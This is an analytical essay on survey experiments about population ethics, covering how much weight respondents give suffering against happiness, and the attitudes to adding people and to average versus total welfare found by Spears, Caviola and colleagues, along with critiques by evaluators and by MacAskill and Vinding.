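Several surveys asked related questions without measuring an exchange rate. In *Making people happy or making happy people?*, the economist Dean Spears (2017) found that participants were more likely to choose an option when he increased its population, so they didn't ignore numbers altogether. In one of his studies, which Caviola and colleagues summarise, participants ranked populations of "10 billion" or "many more" people. When everyone had an excellent life, 46% thought the larger population was better, compared with 35% when everyone had a good life. When everyone had a bad life, 69% thought the smaller population was better.

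More people therefore objected to additional bad lives than welcomed additional good ones. But some participants' comments showed they were worried about overpopulation. This worry would lower support for the larger population in all three cases and so exaggerate the difference. Spears also didn't measure how strongly people held these preferences.

In *The Asymmetry of Population Ethics*, Spears (2019) tested how many people accept the asymmetry. Participants considered a couple who had two children and were deciding whether to have a third. They judged whether various facts counted morally for or against having the child, including that the child would be very happy or very unhappy. In two versions, with 232 and 186 participants, about 75% thought that both facts mattered. Only 12.5% and 15.1% accepted the asymmetry by judging that the unhappiness mattered and the happiness didn't.

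This is good evidence that few of these participants held the strict asymmetry, but it reveals little about their N-ratios. Someone who thinks misery matters a thousand times as much as happiness would still say that both matter. In another study, Spears told each of 426 people how good the child's life would be on a scale from 0 to 10. Each extra point raised the share who saw a reason to have the child by about 5 percentage points and lowered the share who saw a reason not to by about 9. Participants may have given bad lives more weight, but nobody knows whether they considered the steps on the scale equal.

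Spears also found a framing effect. In the version with 232 participants, about 80% of those who read about the unhappy life first said that both facts mattered, compared with 68% of those who read about the happy life first. The effect appeared mainly among people who did badly on the Cognitive Reflection Test, three maths puzzles with tempting wrong answers. Spears suggests that some people feel drawn to the asymmetry but reject it when they think more carefully.

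In 2019 a researcher working on a planned book by William MacAskill asked 403 college-educated Americans to compare two civilisations that would last a million years, one with ten billion people in each generation and the other with one billion. The question stated that people in both would be equally happy and that neither would have problems with resources, the environment or overpopulation. The average answer was 3.56 on a scale from 1 (strongly prefer the smaller) to 7 (strongly prefer the larger), slightly in favour of the smaller civilisation, even though respondents had just read an argument for larger populations. But of the 74 who strongly preferred the smaller one, 25 mentioned resources and 22 mentioned crowding, so they had not accepted the question's assumptions.

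In the online discussion of the results, one reader suggested comparing two billion people with three billion, both well below the present population. Another pointed to Althaus's literature review, which discusses Spears's 2017 study. A third noted that the question omits how happy the people are. Someone who thinks suffering outweighs happiness in a typical life would prefer the smaller civilisation even on the total view, so that preference may reflect a high N-ratio rather than a preference about population size itself.

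## What respondents said about suffering, happiness and population size

The 2022 paper Althaus co-wrote reports nine online experiments with American adults. Caviola and colleagues recruited most of them through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and paid each participant 35 to 45 cents. Effective Altruism Funds and the Center on Long-Term Risk, where Althaus worked at the time, funded the research.

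The experiments differ from the survey Althaus planned in 2018. The participants came from the general public, and each answered only a few similar questions instead of thirty varied dilemmas. The results therefore can't show whether people have a general N-ratio.

The abstract gives a total of 5,776 participants, but the samples reported in the text add up to 4,776. After the researchers excluded people who failed checks or rejected the questions' assumptions, 4,191 remained. The abstract's figure is almost certainly a typing error and doesn't affect the results. An April 2021 preprint by Caviola and colleagues gave a total of 4,374, which is 402 fewer than 4,776, and one of the nine experiments had 402 recruits.

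### How many happy people make up for the unhappy ones

In the first experiment (Study 1a), participants imagined a world of 1,000 people. Some of them always felt as good as someone falling in love, and the others always felt as bad as someone being tortured. Participants stated what percentage would have to be happy for the world to be better than no world at all. The average answer was about 76%, or roughly three happy people for each unhappy one.

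Another group imagined that everyone in the world had both kinds of experience, and said what share of the time people would have to be happy. Their average answer was 75%. In the first version, the tortured people get nothing in return for their suffering, while in the second, everyone shares the good and the bad. The two groups gave similar answers, which suggests that the unfairness of the first version had little influence on them.

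Participants may have thought that torture is more intense than falling in love, so the ratio of three to one isn't an N-ratio. In the next experiment (Study 1b), the researchers introduced a scale from −100, the worst suffering imaginable, to +100, the best bliss imaginable, and told participants that level 1 in either direction was only slightly different from feeling nothing. Each of the 356 participants then considered one of four worlds. The last column of the table gives the answer of someone who takes the scale literally, weighs happiness and suffering equally, and understands "mildly" as level 1.

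| Happy people | Unhappy people | Average share who must be happy | Happy people per unhappy person | Share needed with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely happy | Extremely unhappy | 72% | 2.6 | just over 50% |
| Mildly happy | Mildly unhappy | 65% | 1.8 | just over 50% |
| Extremely happy | Mildly unhappy | 62% | 1.6 | about 1% |
| Mildly happy | Extremely unhappy | 82% | 4.5 | about 99% |

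Participants required more happy people when the suffering was extreme and when the happiness was mild, as one would expect, but their answers varied far less than the intensities did. Taken literally, the third row implies that a unit of suffering weighs about 160 times as much as a unit of happiness, and the fourth that it weighs only 1/22 as much. Different people answered each version, so nobody contradicted themselves, but these numbers are unlikely to measure a stable exchange rate. Participants may have thought that a good world needs a comfortable majority of happy people, and adjusted the size of that majority slightly to fit the version they saw.

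Study 1c offers better evidence that people give suffering extra weight. The researchers described a world of mild experiences in which the good and bad ones were exactly equally intense, and anyone who had an hour of each would consider the two hours neutral overall. The 278 participants in the analysis had all accepted these assumptions, but on average they still wanted 62% of people to be happy, or each person to be happy 60% of the time. This is about one and a half times as much happiness as suffering.

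However, the most common answer was 51%. About 37% of participants answered 50% or 51%, as someone who weighs happiness and suffering equally would. The others, most of whom gave suffering somewhat more weight, must have averaged about 67%, or two to one.

An anonymous economist made a similar objection in *Evaluation 2 of "Population ethical intuitions"* (2025), published by David Reinstein of The Unjournal, which commissions public evaluations of research. The evaluator thought the experiments provided valuable insights, but called it a statistical fallacy to report an average of different moral positions, which may describe nobody's view, as what "people believe".

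### Problems with the percentage question

Stijn Bruers, who had commented on Althaus's original post, wrote the other evaluation, *Evaluation 1 of "Population ethical intuitions"* (2025). Bruers rated the work highly but thought the researchers had overlooked an explanation for their results. The researchers had asked participants when a world would be positive overall. Bruers suggested that participants may want a clear majority of happy people before calling a world positive, and an equally clear majority of unhappy people before calling it negative.

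Suppose someone says that 75% of people must be happy for a world to be positive. If this person gives suffering three times the weight of happiness, they should call a world negative once more than 25% are unhappy. If Bruers is right that they want a clear majority, they might treat happiness and suffering symmetrically, calling a world negative only when 75% are unhappy and considering everything in between roughly neutral. Also asking what percentage must be unhappy for a world to be negative would distinguish the two explanations. Bruers's explanation can't account for the people who answered 51%, who evidently didn't want a clear majority, but it could account for much of the apparent extra weight that the other respondents gave to suffering.

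A percentage scale is also badly suited to Althaus's original purpose. If the experiences are equally intense, an N-ratio of 100 corresponds to an answer of 99.0%, and one of 10,000 to 99.99%. In the earlier example with an E-ratio of 1,000, the priority switches at an N-ratio of 500, so only answers above 99.8% would favour reducing suffering. Extreme answers also hardly affect the average. If one person in a hundred demanded a million happy people for each unhappy one, instead of answering 61%, the average would rise by only 0.4 percentage points. The researchers have published their data, so others can at least count how many participants answered 99% or more.

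Other formats produced higher ratios. In a pilot study, the researchers asked 172 participants to imagine a new world containing 10 people who generally suffer, and to say how many generally happy people it would also need before they would push a button to create it. The median answer was 1,000. This 100:1 ratio is far higher than those in the main experiments, although "generally suffer" sounds much milder than constant torture. As with Rozin and Royzman's button, participants may have been unwilling to cause the suffering themselves, though Caviola and colleagues add that other differences in wording may have contributed.

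That reluctance can't explain the answers in another pilot, in which participants judged only whether a world was positive. Instead of giving a percentage, they stated how many extremely happy people there would have to be for each extremely unhappy person. The median was 8.5, compared with 3 to 4 when the researchers asked for a percentage. The two formats are mathematically equivalent, but switching between them affected the answers more than large changes in the intensity of the experiences did.

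Althaus mocked these results in an online comment. He imagined optimists and pessimists about the future taking turns celebrating whichever trade ratio suited them, until the next one horrified them. In the end they shook hands and agreed to do less descriptive ethics. He also seriously warned against drawing strong conclusions from a single study of this kind.

### Adding one person

The researchers asked whether a world becomes better or worse when it gains one person. Participants answered on a scale from 1 (much worse) to 7 (much better), with 4 meaning equally good. In Study 2a, 157 people considered a world of one million people whose lives were neutral. On average, they rated adding a person in constant bliss at 5.1 and adding one in constant misery at 3.1, about equally far from the midpoint. They rated even the addition of a person with a neutral life as a slight improvement, at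 4.2.

In Study 2b, 369 people each considered adding one person, either happy or unhappy, to a world that was either empty or already contained 10 billion neutral people. In the empty world, ratings averaged 5.6 for a happy person and 2.4 for an unhappy one, compared with 4.7 and 3.1 in the populated one. The added person mattered more in the empty world, but participants again rated adding a happy person about as good as adding an unhappy person was bad. Fewer than 2% answered that the question made no sense or that they didn't know.

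These results are evidence against both the intuition of neutrality and the asymmetry as descriptions of what most people think. They are much weaker evidence that people give happiness and suffering equal weight, because someone with a very high N-ratio could still choose the two ends of the scale. The second evaluator also warned that some of the paper's experiments may have been too small for a null result to be strong evidence of no difference.

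The wording mattered here too. In a pilot, 101 participants considered a magical machine that could create a new person at the push of a button. They rated pushing the button to create a happy person 4.4, only just better than neutral, and to create an unhappy person 1.4, close to "extremely bad". Taken alone, this pilot would suggest that the public accepts something close to the asymmetry.

The researchers had expected participants to give the unhappy newcomer more weight, as in the percentage experiments. They suggest that people may judge a change to a population differently from its final state. Someone could think that each happy newcomer improves the world as much as each unhappy one harms it, and still want a large majority of happy people before calling the whole world good. Bruers offers a simpler explanation, that the percentage question itself creates the apparent extra weight,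 in which case the results would not conflict.

### Larger and smaller populations

In Study 3a, 789 people compared civilisations that would last for millions of years and differed only in size. One group considered happy civilisations and the other unhappy ones. Everyone then made the same comparisons for civilisations whose inhabitants had neutral lives. The table shows the average ratings, from 1 (strongly prefer the smaller) to 7 (strongly prefer the larger).

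| Sizes compared | Happy | Neutral | Unhappy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 and 10,000 | 5.12 | 4.65 | 3.04 |
| 1 million and 10 million | 4.33 | 3.98 | 2.56 |
| 1 billion and 10 billion | 3.71 | 3.48 | 2.32 |

Participants preferred a happy civilisation of 10,000 people to one of 1,000, but they slightly preferred one billion happy people to 10 billion. When the civilisations were unhappy, participants preferred the smaller one, and this preference grew stronger as the numbers rose. Caviola and colleagues call this asymmetric scope sensitivity. When participants named an ideal size, the median was 1.5 million for a happy civilisation and 100 for an unhappy one. The researchers don't know why the median for an unhappy civilisation wasn't zero, which would seem the obvious answer.

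The neutral column suggests that much of this trend has little to do with happiness or suffering. Participants also turned against larger neutral civilisations as the numbers rose, perhaps because they imagined crowding. The researchers had told them there would be several Earth-like planets and no overpopulation, and excluded people who didn't accept this, but some participants still mentioned crowding in their comments.

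Comparing the other columns with the neutral one roughly corrects for this. At the smallest size, making everyone happy raises the rating by 0.47 points, and making everyone unhappy lowers it by 1.61. At the largest size, the differences are 0.23 and 1.16. Suffering still has the larger effect at every size, and the researchers also found this asymmetry in a statistical analysis that controlled for the neutral ratings. But after the correction, the effects of suffering and happiness both shrink as the population grows, whereas the uncorrected effect of suffering increased.

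This makes it doubtful that participants really thought additional happy people were bad once there were a billion, because people in the other experiment thought a happy person would improve a world that already contained 10 billion.

### Average against total welfare

The last three experiments tested whether people care about average or total happiness. In Study 3b, the two civilisations had the same total, for example 4,000 people at level 60 and 6,000 at level 40. Participants clearly preferred the higher average. They also preferred 6,000 people at −40 to 4,000 at −60.

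In Study 3c, participants compared a small civilisation that had higher average happiness with a larger one that had more total happiness. They preferred 100,000 people at level 90 to 1,000 at level 100, which is consistent with the total view. They were about evenly divided when the larger civilisation was at level 70. When it was at level 50, they preferred the smaller one, even if the larger had a billion people and 500,000 times as much total happiness.

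In Study 3d, participants compared two civilisations. One had 1,000 people at −100, the worst suffering imaginable, and the other had the same 1,000 people plus another 1,000 at −90. On average, participants judged the second civilisation better, which is the awkward consequence of averagism mentioned earlier.

Most of them probably don't accept this as a principle. When the researchers asked in general terms about adding unhappy people who are less unhappy than the current average, respondents typically said it would be bad. About 35% of those who judged unhappy civilisations rejected the principle in general but leaned towards it in the concrete cases. The researchers suspect that people looked at each civilisation as a whole, perhaps as if its happiness and unhappiness were parts of one life.

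In the last two experiments, the researchers told some participants to follow their first reaction and others to think carefully. Reflection moved the answers towards the total view, but not very far. With happy civilisations at levels 100 and 70, the average rose from 3.5 to 4.2 on the seven-point scale, where 4 means equally good. Reflecting participants still leaned towards 1,000 people at level 100 over a billion at level 50. They also leaned towards the civilisation with the extra people at −90, and in that experiment reflection had no statistically significant effect on answers about unhappy civilisations.

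The second evaluator doubted whether such numbers mean anything to participants, and criticised the "hedonic arithmetic" behind them. Real people adapt, so someone at +100 would probably drift down and someone at −50 would probably drift up. The experiments can stipulate that lives stay at one level, but participants have never known such a life. Many participants also struggled with the sums, and only 47% recognised that the civilisations in Study 3b had equal totals. In Study 3c the researchers excluded 159 of 622 recruits for misunderstanding level 0, which most of them took to mean extreme unhappiness. The results had the same pattern when the researchers left out people who got the sums wrong, and when they put the excluded recruits back in, so this confusion doesn't explain the main findings. It is still a reason not to take the exact ratios seriously.

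### Different conclusions about priorities

Caviola and colleagues consider it too early to draw practical conclusions, but they suggest that many people, especially after careful reflection, may support a broadly totalist position, which would give future generations far more weight than they currently receive. The experiments support the claim that most people care about totals to some extent, but they don't justify attributing the total view itself to people who would give up a billion good lives for a thousand excellent ones. Even if people were totalists, their priorities would depend on their N-ratios.

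The philosopher William MacAskill cited the study in *What We Owe the Future* (2022), in a chapter on whether it is good to make happy people. He reported that participants were as positive about a new happy person as they were negative about a new unhappy one. Magnus Vinding, a writer on suffering-focused ethics, objected that MacAskill had left out the study's evidence for an asymmetry, including the three-to-one ratio and the answers about large populations. The result MacAskill reported bears directly on his question, but readers who see only that result could easily conclude that the public weighs happiness and suffering equally, which the other experiments make doubtful.

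Vinding draws the opposite conclusion about priorities in the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Popular views of population ethics imply a priority on preventing worst-case outcomes*. If people care less and less about making a happy population larger, but more and more about keeping an unhappy one small, they should consider it more important to prevent a vast miserable population than to create a vast happy one. He expects the difference to be at least as large for populations of trillions. He claims that governments that represented their citizens' values would adopt this priority, and that people who work to prevent the worst futures can therefore claim more democratic support than those who want to create an enormous happy civilisation. He doesn't claim that these popular views make the priority right.

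Vinding acknowledges that nobody has tested populations of that size and that worries about overpopulation may have influenced the answers. The second problem is more serious than he allows, because the neutral ratings account for the growing aversion to large unhappy populations. His more modest conclusion, that people care more about avoiding large unhappy populations than about creating large happy ones, still holds after correcting for this. He also cites a survey by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, in which 14,866 people chose aims for a future civilisation. About a third ranked minimising suffering first, more than chose any other aim. This partly supports his view, although people who rank that aim first may still think extinction would be worse than a future with a great deal of suffering.

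New surveys could settle some of these disagreements. Reinstein recommends repeating the experiments in other countries and with different wording, but he searched for follow-up studies and found none. Researchers at the London School of Economics later surveyed people about priorities for improving wellbeing at different levels (*What is the public's social welfare function?*, 2026). That question is related, but the survey did not replicate the 2022 experiments.
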